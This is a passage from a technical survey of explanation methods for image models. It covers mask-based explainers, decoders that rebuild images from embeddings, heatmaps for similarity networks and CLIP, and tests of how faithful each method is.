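where lower is better. The explainer scored 0.318 for GoogLeNet, against 0.451 for gradient maps and 0.284 for hand-drawn boxes. This is good evidence that the regions contain real evidence for the class, although a rectangle cannot test the precise outline.

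The outline of a mask may reveal the class. Rong and colleagues found that a network could often infer the class from the shape of the removed region alone. For a photo of a horse, Stalder and colleagues' sharp masks leave a horse-shaped piece of the photo on a black background, which a classifier might recognise by its silhouette. Filling the kept region with plain grey and running the classifier again would show how much the shape contributes.

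In medical images, an unnatural filling might look like disease. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020) therefore trained another network to fill removed parts of mammograms with healthy-looking tissue. The explainer looks for a small region whose replacement makes the classifier label the scan healthy. It located 45% of the marked masses, compared with at most 28% for Grad-CAM and 30% for gradient maps. Healthy-looking fillings avoid black patches, but the explanation also depends on how well the filling network draws healthy tissue.

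### Learning where objects usually are

An explainer can lower its loss by learning to find objects, without learning much about the classifier. When Dabkowski and Gal always gave the explainer the correct class during training, it masked the dominant object regardless of the class. They fixed this by supplying a wrong class 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases.

They also compared their masks with a fixed box in the centre of the image. The box failed to locate the object in 46.3% of ImageNet photographs, and their explainer for GoogLeNet failed in 36.9%. The explainer had therefore learned more than the tendency of objects to be in the middle. But a network that finds objects without using the classifier would pass this test. It would also pass Stalder and colleagues' test with cats and dogs, because a dog detector leaves little of a cat visible.

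Stalder and colleagues trained their explainer from scratch so that it could not use knowledge of object outlines from earlier training. However, they chose the target masks using the true labels rather than the classifier's predictions, which rewards the explainer for finding objects that the classifier misses. They acknowledge that where the two networks disagree, the explainer may have learned to detect the object better. Its mask would then help locate the object but would not correctly explain the classifier's decision.

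Other examples suggest that their explainer did learn from the classifier. Its masks for trains included the tracks. In one photograph without a bottle, the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%, and the explainer also highlighted a region for that class. These examples are not decisive, because another network trained on the same photographs could make the same mistakes. A stronger test would train explainers for two classifiers, only one of which relies on a planted cue, and check whether only that classifier's explainer marks the cue.

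Lenis and colleagues report that their method passes the weight-randomisation test, because random weights produced pure noise. If they randomised the explainer's own weights, this is weak evidence that the explanations depend on what the classifier has learned, since an untrained explainer would produce noise with any classifier.

Even a mask that is faithful to the model may be only one of several. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) trains a small network on one image at a time. The network takes a pixel's position and a desired mask area, and outputs the pixel's mask value. For some photographs, different starting weights led to plausible masks that did not overlap. Each mask can be correct if its region is enough for the model's answer, but a user who sees only one might think the model needs that region. An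 explainer trained on many images also gives just one mask per image, so it would be useful to compare explainers trained from different starting weights.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

A decoder can also draw what the embedding contains. *Perception Visualization* (Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi, 2022) explains a ResNet-50 by training a decoder to rebuild each photograph from the network's last feature maps, a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The decoder enlarges the grid with transposed convolutions and receives nothing from earlier layers, which still hold fine detail.

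The training loss has three parts. With weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the first two compare the rebuilt picture y with the original x by squared error and by SSIM. The third, with a weight of 0.4, follows Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) and compares their embeddings. If E is the part of the network that computes the embedding, this term is

Σ (E(y) − E(x))².

Comparing embeddings favours a picture that the network would encode in the same way as the original. Without this comparison, the decoder might learn to restore the original photograph even where the network had encoded it incorrectly.

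The final explanation combines the picture with a Grad-CAM heatmap m:

explanation = (1 − m) + m · y.

Regions that Grad-CAM scores 0 become white, and regions that it scores 1 show the rebuilt picture. In one example, the network classified a neon sign as a television, and the explanation showed a screen-like rectangle. A heatmap would have shown only that the network relied on the sign.

Giulivi and colleagues tested whether this type of explanation helps people predict a model's answers. Each of 98 participants saw 30 photographs with either this explanation or a Grad-CAM heatmap. For each photograph, they chose which of four classes the model had predicted or answered that they could not tell. Random guessing among the four classes would be correct 25% of the time.

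| Explanation | Model was wrong (14 photographs) | Model was right (16 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.3% | 95.9% |
| Perception Visualization | 35.0% | 75.5% |

People shown Grad-CAM mostly named the object they saw, which was correct only when the model was. The rebuilt pictures helped people notice the model's errors but also made them doubt its correct answers. Over all 30 photographs, the two groups were about equally accurate, at roughly 55% with Grad-CAM and 57% with the rebuilt pictures. The method is therefore more useful to an engineer who already knows that the model was wrong, which is the use Giulivi and colleagues intended. More people abandoned the survey that used rebuilt pictures, so the 40 who finished it may have been more patient than the 58 in the Grad-CAM group.

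### Detail that the embedding lacks

A rebuilt picture contains information from the decoder as well as from the embedding. Suppose an embedding records that there is a dog but not its colour, and half the dogs in the training photographs are black (0) and half are white (1). Painting every dog black gives an average squared error of 0.5, while painting them all grey (0.5) gives 0.25. A decoder trained on squared error therefore paints the dog grey, and the lost information appears as blur.

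A decoder trained to make realistic pictures might make the dog black or white instead. This can happen in a generative adversarial network, where a second network is trained to tell the decoder's pictures from real photographs. The picture would look sharper, but its colour would be a guess based on the training data, and some blur is better than invented detail in an explanation. Comparing embeddings would not catch a wrong colour, since black and white dogs have the same embedding in this example. Giulivi and colleagues tried adversarial training and found that it did not help, so their pictures remained blurry.

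The decoder could also have invented detail in its picture of the neon sign. Giulivi and colleagues trained it on photographs labelled with 20 classes, including televisions but not neon signs, so it may have turned a vague bright rectangle into a television. To check this, they trained another decoder on 8,000 ImageNet photographs. Its pictures kept the main features, including traces of a train, a dog and a television for photographs the network had misclassified. This suggests that those features come from the embedding, but the evidence is a few examples judged by eye, and two decoders trained on everyday photographs may fill gaps in similar ways. Researchers could test a single feature without a decoder by changing a detail in the original photograph, such as the dog's colour, and measuring whether the embedding changes.

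Even a perfect reconstruction of what the embedding contains would not show which of that information the classification layer uses. Adding Grad-CAM narrows the picture to a region, but it cannot show whether the model used a cat's shape or its colour. To find that out, a researcher would have to change each one separately and run the model again.

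## Which regions make two images match

Some networks have no classification layer and output the embedding itself. Engineers train these similarity networks to give images of the same thing nearby embeddings and images of different things distant ones. A face-recognition program compares a new photograph's embedding with those of known people, and a product-search program compares it with those of a catalogue. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (Govindappa, 2026) explains why classifiers are poorly suited to product search. Catalogues can hold millions of products and change constantly, so a classifier would need frequent retraining, while a similarity network only has to compute embeddings for the new images.

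Training often uses the triplet loss, which Govindappa traces to the face-recognition network FaceNet. It takes an image a, another image p of the same thing and an image n of something else. With D as the squared distance between two embeddings and δ as a fixed margin, the loss is

max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + δ).

If the distances are 0.5 and 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. Training moves the embeddings until the gap between the two distances reaches the margin.

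Heatmap methods for classifiers explain a logit, which a similarity network does not have, so they do not apply directly. A similarity score also depends on both images. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) points out that replacing one image can change which features of the other matter. A striped shirt might match one photograph because of its stripes and another because of its collar, so no single heatmap of the shirt could explain both matches.

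### Splitting a similarity into pairs of positions

Many similarity networks compute an embedding by averaging the vectors at all positions of the last feature maps. Let a₁ to aₙ be these vectors for one image and b₁ to bₘ those for another. The embeddings are E = (1/n) Σ aᵢ and F = (1/m) Σ bⱼ. Multiplying out the two sums gives

E · F = (1/nm) Σ aᵢ · bⱼ, summed over all i and j.

The dot product of the embeddings is therefore the average of the dot products over all pairs of positions. Suppose the first image has the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (1, 0) twice. The embeddings are (1, 0.5) and (1, 0), and their dot product is 1:

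| | Second image, position 1: (1, 0) | Second image, position 2: (1, 0) | Share of the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image, position 1: (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First image, position 2: (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the similarity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The four products average 1, and all of that average comes from the first position of the first image. In the second image, both positions contribute equally.

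*Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) uses the shares in the margins of this table to make one heatmap for each image. In one example, a network matched rooms from two different hotels, and the heatmaps highlighted similar light fixtures mounted on the headboards. Earlier methods showed only the few features that contributed most to a match, which can leave out most of the similarity. Stylianou and colleagues found that across 1,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person, the top ten of 512 features accounted for less than 30% of the similarity.

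*Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) also uses the individual entries of the table. A user can pick a position in one image and see how strongly it matches each position in the other. In a pair of face photographs, the ordinary heatmap of the second face highlighted only the eyes. The entries for its mouth showed that it still matched the mouth in the first photograph, although it contributed little overall.

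### Normalisation and max-pooling

Most similarity networks use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings. In the example, the lengths are 1.118 and 1, so the similarity falls from 1 to 0.894. Every share shrinks by the same factor, so the heatmap looks the same.

But the lengths of the embeddings also depend on what is in the images. The second position of the first image has a share of zero, yet setting its vector to (0, 0) would raise the cosine similarity from 0.894 to 1. The vector lowers the similarity by lengthening the first image's embedding in a direction that the second image's embedding does not share. The decomposition omits this effect, so a region that reduces the similarity can appear irrelevant.

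Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by their average gradient, can explain the cosine similarity instead of a logit. In the example, the derivatives for the two numbers of the first embedding are in the ratio 1 to −2. Multiplying them by the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) gives the positions scores of 2 and −2. The negative score correctly shows that the second position works against the match, although Grad-CAM's final ReLU would remove it. The scores add up to zero, as they always do with average pooling, because lengthening an embedding doesn't change its cosine similarity. They therefore cannot divide the similarity among the positions. Zhu and colleagues also show that normalisation takes weight away from the strongest channels, which scatters the heatmap. (A channel is one number in the embedding, together with the feature map it comes from.)

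Some networks use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each feature map. Stylianou and colleagues assign that value to the position where it occurred, or divide it equally among tied positions, and treat the rest of the map as zero. With max-pooling, the embeddings in the example become (2, 1) and (1, 0). Their dot product is 2, which again comes entirely from the first position.

This split is also exact, but it gives a position either full credit or none. If one position has the value 2 and another has 1.9, the second gets nothing, even though removing the first would lower the embedding only to 1.9. Stylianou and colleagues compared two face networks that differed in their pooling, and the one with average pooling had larger highlighted regions. In one photograph, its highlights were mainly on the glasses, while those of the max-pooling network were more on the eyebrows.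 The networks may have relied on different features, but max-pooling would produce smaller regions in any case, because fewer positions get credit.

Zhu and colleagues extend the method to networks with fully connected layers after the last feature maps. For any one image, a ReLU acts as a fixed mask, so these layers are equivalent to a linear function plus constants. The constants add terms to the similarity that don't belong to any pair of positions, and the user has to decide whether to include them in the heatmap.

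### Tests on birds and streets

Zhu and colleagues tested their heatmaps on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They drew a box around the largest region above a threshold. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was more than half of the area the two covered together.

| Threshold | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM without normalisation | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
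| 0.2 | 16.3% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| 0.4 | 9.4% | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| 0.6 | 1.5% | 48.3% | 28.0% |

Normalisation clearly hurt Grad-CAM on this test. Without it, Grad-CAM's best result was close to the decomposition's, and at a threshold of 0.6 Grad-CAM was well ahead. Crowd workers preferred the decomposition to Grad-CAM without normalisation, by 41.1% to 25.2%. The two tests measure how well the heatmaps cover birds and how reasonable they look, so the results are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

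A test with street photographs gives better evidence about the pairs of positions. Zhu and colleagues trained a network to match street panoramas with aerial photographs of the same place, then rotated the aerial photographs and tried to recover the angle from the heatmaps. One method compared the brightest points in the two heatmaps. The other took the brightest point in the panorama's heatmap and found the aerial position that matched it best. The second method came within 3.5 degrees for more than 16% of 8,884 image pairs, compared with less than 12% for the first and about 2% for guessing. Many of the failures were off by 180 degrees, because a road looks much the same in both directions. The paired positions therefore often linked views of the same object, which two separate heatmaps cannot do.

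The pairs can also help explain mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used the vector at a person's shoes to search for people with similar shoes. One of the top results had no shoes in it, and the matching positions showed that the network had linked the shoes to a purse, possibly because both were red.

### Heatmaps for a single image

In *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) produce a heatmap without requiring a second image. They first build a database from the training images. For each image, they form 50 triplets, calculate Grad-CAM weights with the triplet loss in place of the logit, and average the weights. They keep the 50 highest of the 2,048 weights and store them with the image's embedding. To explain a new image, they find the training image with the nearest embedding and apply its stored weights to the new image's feature maps, which requires no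 backward pass or label.

On CUB, the full procedure put an average of 76.0% of the heatmap inside the hand-drawn box around the bird, compared with 54.3% for a uniform heatmap. Using all the weights from a single triplet gave 61.5%, and using all the weights from 50 triplets gave 64.3%, so most of the improvement came from dropping weights. With Grad-CAM++, a single triplet gave 77.2%, and the full procedure raised this only to 77.6%.

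The borrowed weights can be wrong for the new image. When Chen and colleagues applied their bird network to everyday photographs, the heatmaps usually highlighted birds, but one highlighted a dog. The nearest training image is always a bird, so its weights favour bird features whatever the new photograph shows.

The signs of the weights are also a problem. The triplet loss is high when the match is bad, so strengthening a feature map with a large positive derivative would make the match worse. As published, the method keeps exactly these feature maps. The formula therefore seems to select evidence against the correct match, although Chen and colleagues present the heatmaps as showing what matters for the network's decision.

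*Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (Bachhawat, 2024) replaces the triplets with a target embedding, such as the average for the bird's species, and explains the dot product of the image's embedding with this target. On CUB, 78.9% of the heatmap fell inside the box. Another version, which uses the image's own embedding scaled to length 1 as the target, scored 77.6%. Its dot product is just the length of the image's embedding, so its heatmap contains no information about any other image or species. A high score on this test therefore shows that the heatmap is mostly on the bird, but not that it explains why the network matched the bird with another.

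### Similar Feature Activation Maps

Liao, Akpudo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning*, return to pairs of images but weight whole feature maps instead of positions. A channel gets a high weight if its values in the two embeddings are close. With dₖ as the squared difference in channel k, the weight after rescaling is

wₖ = (d_max − dₖ) / (d_max − d_min),

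where d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest squared differences. The Similar Feature Activation Map is the weighted sum of an image's feature maps. It works with ordinary distances as well as cosine similarity, and Liao and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues' decomposition cannot explain a network that uses ordinary distances.

The heatmap does not add up to the similarity, because a channel's weight measures how close its values are in the two embeddings, not how much it contributes to their similarity. For example, the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.96. The first two channels contribute 0.48 each but get a weight of 0, because they differ most between the images. The third channel is inactive in both images, so it contributes nothing but gets a weight of 1. Its feature map is empty, so the whole heatmap is blank even though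 the images match almost perfectly. Liao and colleagues argue that the weight rises with a channel's contribution to the cosine similarity, but their formula contains other terms that also vary between channels.

Such an extreme case is unlikely with thousands of channels. If only a few channels differ strongly, most weights will be close to 1, and the heatmap will resemble a plain sum of the feature maps. It will then show where the network is active, much as VisualBackProp does, and will depend little on the other image.

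Liao and colleagues tested the method on CUB with the same kind of box test:

| Method | Network using cosine similarity | Network using distance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar Feature Activation Map | 69.1% | 69.7% |
| Grad-FAM | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| RAM | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Decomposition | 58.8% | – |
| CG-RAM | 20.2% | 16.4% |

The other three methods also weight feature maps. RAM and Grad-FAM use only the image being explained, while CG-RAM uses the gradient of the similarity. The new method's lead is large, but all the results use a threshold of 0.2. Zhu and colleagues' decomposition did poorly at that threshold in their own test and much better at 0.4, so the methods might rank differently at another threshold.

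Liao and colleagues also randomised the network's weights, starting from the first layer, and the heatmap of an example image no longer highlighted the bird. This is a weak test of the method, because randomising the early layers changes the feature maps, so almost any weighted sum of them would change too.

### Naming what matched

Plummer and colleagues pair each heatmap with a named attribute, such as "golden" or "striped", to show, for example, whether a gold necklace matched a ring because of its colour or its shape. Their method, SANE, works with any similarity network because it only needs the network's scores.

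SANE makes the heatmap by hiding random parts of one image, as RISE does for classifiers, and recording how the similarity changes. Plummer and colleagues also tried hiding parts of both images, but this usually gave worse deletion and insertion scores. They illustrate the problem with two garments that match because both have a special button. Hiding one button lowers the similarity, but hiding both may leave it high, so the results conflict.

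A separate network then scores the attributes, using 205 labels for fashion photographs or 85 for animals. The method ranks each attribute by combining how likely it is to be present, how well its location matches the heatmap, and how much the similarity network generally depends on it, as measured by TCAV.

To test the attribute SANE chose, Plummer and colleagues replaced an image with similar ones that lacked that attribute and measured the change in the pair's similarity. For animals, similarity fell by 24.1% with SANE's attribute and by 8.5% with a random one. It fell by 22.0% with TCAV alone, which ranks attributes in the same order for every pair, and by only 10.7% with SANE without TCAV. Most of the effect therefore came from knowing which attributes matter to the network in general, rather than from explaining the particular pair. For fashion, similarity fell by 11.8% with the full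 method, 8.5% with TCAV and 6.3% with a random attribute.

They also ran a study with 59 people. Each participant saw sets of three images and guessed which of two the network had rated the better match for the third. Different groups saw different explanations:

| Explanation | Fashion, correct | Fashion, found it helpful | Animals, correct | Animals, found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
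| Random heatmaps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Heatmaps | 56.7% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| SANE's attributes | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Heatmaps and attributes | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

Everyone who saw the fashion heatmaps found them helpful, yet they guessed less accurately than people who saw no explanation. Plummer and colleagues suggest that participants misread why a region was highlighted. On both datasets, participants shown only attributes did better than those shown no explanation. Each of the study's seven groups had about eight people, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The results are a reason to measure what users learn from a heatmap instead of asking whether they like it, but do not establish that heatmaps do harm.

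SANE can only name attributes that someone has labelled. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use sparse autoencoders to learn the features instead. They measure a feature's importance by removing it from each image's embedding in turn and adding the two drops in similarity. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the most important feature responded to stripes. Another of the top five seemed to represent the contrast between a garment and its background, which a shop would probably not want its search to depend on.

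A linear model predicted the cosine similarity from these scores with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for scores based on gradients. Roberts and colleagues take this as evidence that their explanations are faithful. But they prove that if the autoencoder reconstructs the embeddings exactly, the scores add up to twice the dot product. Any accurate autoencoder is therefore almost guaranteed to give a good linear prediction, whether or not people understand its features. They note that user studies are still needed.

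### From feature maps to pixels

The decomposition into positions is exact only for the last feature maps, where each position contains information from a wide area of the image. Suppose the left half of an image has stripes, with a strength of 4, and the right half has none. If an earlier layer mixes the halves equally, both positions in the last feature map have the value 2. The decomposition then gives each half an equal share of the similarity, although all the evidence was on the left, so laying the result over the photograph as a heatmap is misleading. Attention can make the problem worse in vision transformers.

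Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, carry the decomposition down to pairs of pixels with a method called BiLRP. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from each number in the embedding back to the pixels, separately for the two images. Let Rₖ(p) be the relevance that pixel p in the first image receives from the k-th number, and Sₖ(q) the same for pixel q in the second. The score for the pair is

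B(p, q) = Σ Rₖ(p) · Sₖ(q), summed over all k.

In ReLU networks without constant terms, LRP conserves relevance, so the scores for all pairs of pixels add up to the dot product of the embeddings.

As with classifiers, conservation does not guarantee faithfulness. Sixt and colleagues found that some LRP rules produce nearly the same heatmap wherever LRP starts. If that happened here, every Rₖ would have the same pattern across the first image, and every Sₖ would have the same pattern across the second. B would then be the product of two fixed heatmaps and could not show which part of one image matched which part of the other. Eberle and colleagues use a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions. As that weight increases, the rule approaches the z⁺ rule, which has this problem.

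BiLRP has still helped find faults in models. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) applied it to PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images. For pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, the similarity came from text printed on both images. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embeddings had an accuracy of 88.6%, with the two classes counted equally, but on one of its two data sources it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

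The same method suggested that CLIP matched photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, and that two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, matched photographs of fish by the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues checked these findings without heatmaps, by measuring classification accuracy. Adding the logo to every truck photograph lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. For fish, they kept only photographs with people in them and balanced the classes. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins. The heatmaps suggested which cues to test, but the drops in accuracy are stronger evidence that the networks relied on them.

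Other researchers start from a middle layer, where each position covers a smaller area. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke and colleagues, 2025) presents PAIR-X, which helps biologists check whether two photographs show the same animal. PAIR-X links positions in the two images whose vectors are each other's closest match, uses LRP to keep the links most relevant to the similarity, and traces these back to the pixels, showing them in different colours. Three experts in giraffe identification found it more helpful than Grad-CAM++, which tends to highlight the animal's whole side.

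The links are easier to read than a full decomposition, but they show only the closest matches, while the network's calculation combines all positions. Shrack and colleagues found that PAIR-X works best for animals with distinctive patterns. For photographs of two different dogs, it may link eyes to eyes and nose to nose. The network may well have relied on these features, so the explanation could be faithful and still persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong match.

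## Heatmaps for models that match images with text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) also compares two embeddings, but one comes from an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, and the other from a separate text encoder. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) describes the training task as pairing images with their captions in a very large dataset. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption relative to other captions.

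CLIP can classify images without further training. A user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one most similar to the image. An ordinary classifier allows one heatmap per class, but a user can make a heatmap for any phrase with CLIP because it can compute how similar that phrase is to the image.

### Comparing each patch with the text

The simplest heatmap compares each image patch's final vector with the text embedding. In CLIP's vision transformers, the image embedding comes from an extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. If CLIP instead averaged its patch vectors, their dot products with the text would average to the total, as they do for two images. But training compares only the class token with texts, so a patch's own vector need not match the words for what the patch shows.

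Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, checked these maps against hand-drawn object outlines. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 100, then subtracted the average score outside the object from the average inside it. For the CLIP model ViT-B/16 on the VOC 2012 photographs, the difference was −19.9. It was negative for all five CLIP models on all four datasets, so the maps were brighter, on average, on the background than on the object. The maps also had bright specks in unrelated places. An empty text produced similar specks, which suggests the specks have little to do with the phrase.

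A bright background is not necessarily a mistake, because CLIP might rely on it, and deletion and insertion tests can help show whether it does. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the map that compares each patch with each word of a caption. Removing the highest-scoring patches first lowered the similarity less than removing patches at random (deletion scores of 23.97 and 20.47). The insertion score was also worse than random (16.24 against 20.47). This map is therefore unfaithful as well as implausible, because it ranks other patches above the ones CLIP needs.

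### Correcting the map with CLIP Surgery

Li and colleagues' method, CLIP Surgery, keeps the trained weights but changes the calculation that produces the map. It makes three changes.

The first is to the attention layers. Each patch normally has three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a patch's query with every key to get the attention weights, then uses these weights to mix the values. Li and colleagues found that patches on an object often drew on the background instead, so a patch showing a dog could end up with information about the grass. CLIP Surgery compares values with values:

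softmax(s · QKᵀ)V becomes softmax(s · VVᵀ)V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and s is a learned scale. Each patch then draws mostly on itself and on similar patches.

Changing several layers in this way made the network unstable, because each layer received inputs unlike those in training. The second change therefore adds a separate path while the original network runs as usual. From the seventh layer on, this path adds up the outputs of the altered attention layers. It leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each patch by itself, because Li and colleagues found that some of them moved the image's representation away from that of the correct text.

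The third change removes the specks. For each patch, CLIP Surgery subtracts the average score over a list of phrases, giving more weight to phrases that match the image well. With equal weights and two phrases, the calculation might look like this:

| Patch shows | Score for "dog" | Score for "grass" | Average | "Dog" minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Grass | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
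| Sky | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The subtraction moves the brightest patch for "dog" from the sky to the dog. If there is only one phrase, the method subtracts the scores for an empty text.

On VOC 2012, the difference between object and background rose from −19.9 to 41.6, and overlap with the outlines rose from 17.4% to 55.8%. Most of the improvement came from the attention layers. On the PASCAL Context dataset, changing only the last attention layer raised the difference from −16.7 to 29.1, and the full method raised it to 34.3.

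The corrected map may not describe the original model, because CLIP never uses the new path to compute a similarity. If a feed-forward layer makes a photograph of a dog less similar to "dog", that is part of how CLIP reached its result, and a faithful explanation should include it. The subtraction causes another mismatch, because adding "wolf" to the list changes the heatmap for "dog" but not the similarity between the photograph and "dog".

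Li and colleagues tested the maps only against human outlines, which measures plausibility. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi later ran deletion and insertion tests on several methods for CLIP in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025). On ImageNet, CLIP Surgery beat the model's raw attention weights on both tests. When the task was to find the right photograph for a caption, it did better on insertion but slightly worse on deletion. Its maps therefore contain some information about which parts of an image affect CLIP's output, but they improved much more in appearance than in faithfulness.

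In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) apply CLIP Surgery to networks that turn geographic coordinates into embeddings. They chose it because it gives better-looking results than Grad-CAM, which can highlight the background on CLIP models, and needs no further training.

### Removing groups of patches

Agarwal and colleagues' method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), leaves CLIP's layers as they are and measures the effect of removing part of the image. It first uses k-means clustering to group patches with similar vectors. With seven groups, one might cover a dog, another the grass and another the sky.

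CCI then blocks one group at a time. In every attention layer, it sets the raw attention scores for the group's patches to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Agarwal and colleagues call this attenuation, but it removes the group completely, like the attention masking that Poolpol and colleagues used on breast scans.

If s is the original similarity to the text and sₖ the similarity without group k, the group's weight is

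wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σ (s − sⱼ), summed over all groups j.

Suppose the similarity is 0.30 and falls to 0.20 without the dog, 0.27 without the grass and 0.29 without the sky. The drops are 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01, so the weights are 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. Every patch in a group gets the group's weight, so the heatmap shows solid regions instead of specks.

Like Hesse and colleagues' test on birds, CCI removes only one part at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears in two groups.

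In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, deletion replaced the highest-scoring pixels with random noise and insertion restored them on a blank image, in each case up to about half the image. The scores are areas under the curve of CLIP's accuracy. For COCO, a set of photographs with captions, accuracy means finding the right photograph for a caption:

| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | COCO deletion | COCO insertion |
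|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.172 | 0.103 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.179 | 0.142 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.065 | 0.181 |

CCI did best on every measure, and its COCO deletion score was about half that of Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method designed for CLIP. As with RISE, part of this lead may come from the method's similarity to the test, although CCI blocks attention while the test adds noise to pixels. The published scores do not include RISE, which would have been an informative comparison.

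### How often the background causes errors

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to study CLIP's mistakes. For each wrong answer, they made a heatmap for the class CLIP had chosen and compared it with a segmentation program's mask of the foreground objects. If the heatmap overlapped more with the background than with the foreground, they counted the error as background-driven.

They applied this to CounterAnimals, a benchmark with an easy set of animal photographs and a hard set meant to test CLIP on unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the share of background-driven errors was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. On ImageNet, the share was 9.1%. Confusion between classes that look alike, such as two species of ape, was much more common. It accounted for 60.4% of errors on CounterAnimals and 46.6% on ImageNet, with a language model used to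 identify similar classes.

These low shares leave out correct answers, so CLIP may still rely on backgrounds often. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, CLIP correctly named a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, because of the water around it. The shares also depend on CCI's heatmaps being right.

Agarwal and colleagues' new benchmark, COVAR, provides a more direct test. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to give each photograph 20 new backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, to 52.2%. Only 15.6% of the errors, or about 7.5% of all images, counted as background-driven. So at least two-thirds of the additional errors were not counted as background-driven, although the editing was meant to change only the background. Losing a helpful background can cause an error even when the heatmap is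 on the object. The editing model may also have damaged some of the objects.

The background-driven share rose to 33.9% when the objects were made smaller, and accuracy fell to 25.0%. Some of that rise may occur simply because a heatmap is more likely to overlap with the background when the background fills most of the picture.

### Crediting pairs of words and patches

The methods so far give each patch one score for a whole phrase. That score cannot show which word a patch matched. Suppose a photograph of a dog and a ball has the caption "dog with ball", and two models give it the same similarity, 0.30:

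| | Model A, "dog" | Model A, "ball" | Model B, "dog" | Model B, "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Ball patch | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Each patch contributes 0.15 in both models, so their heatmaps for the caption are identical, even though model B has matched each word with the wrong object.

Moeller and colleagues calculate the individual entries of such a table by extending Integrated Gradients to two inputs. They start from a black image r and an empty text q, and move in small steps toward the real image a and text b. For each number k in the embedding, they average its derivative along the way, which gives Jₖᵢ for part i of the image and Hₖⱼ for part j of the text. The score for the pair is

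Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · (Σ JₖᵢHₖⱼ) · (bⱼ − qⱼ), with the sum over all k.

Adding up the scores that belong to one patch and one word gives an entry of the table. With f as the similarity, all the entries add up to

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, q) + f(r, q),

apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. Moeller and colleagues assume that the last three terms are close to zero. If they are not, the scores explain only the part of the similarity that depends on the image and text together.

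On OpenAI's original CLIP model, the method scored 16.33 for deleting patches and 24.43 for inserting them, while a random order scored 20.47 on both tests. The three other methods for image-text pairs that improve on directly comparing the final vectors stayed within 0.6 of random on both tests. The new method also located objects best. On COCO, its highest-scoring patch for an object's name fell inside the object's box 79.0% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the direct comparison.

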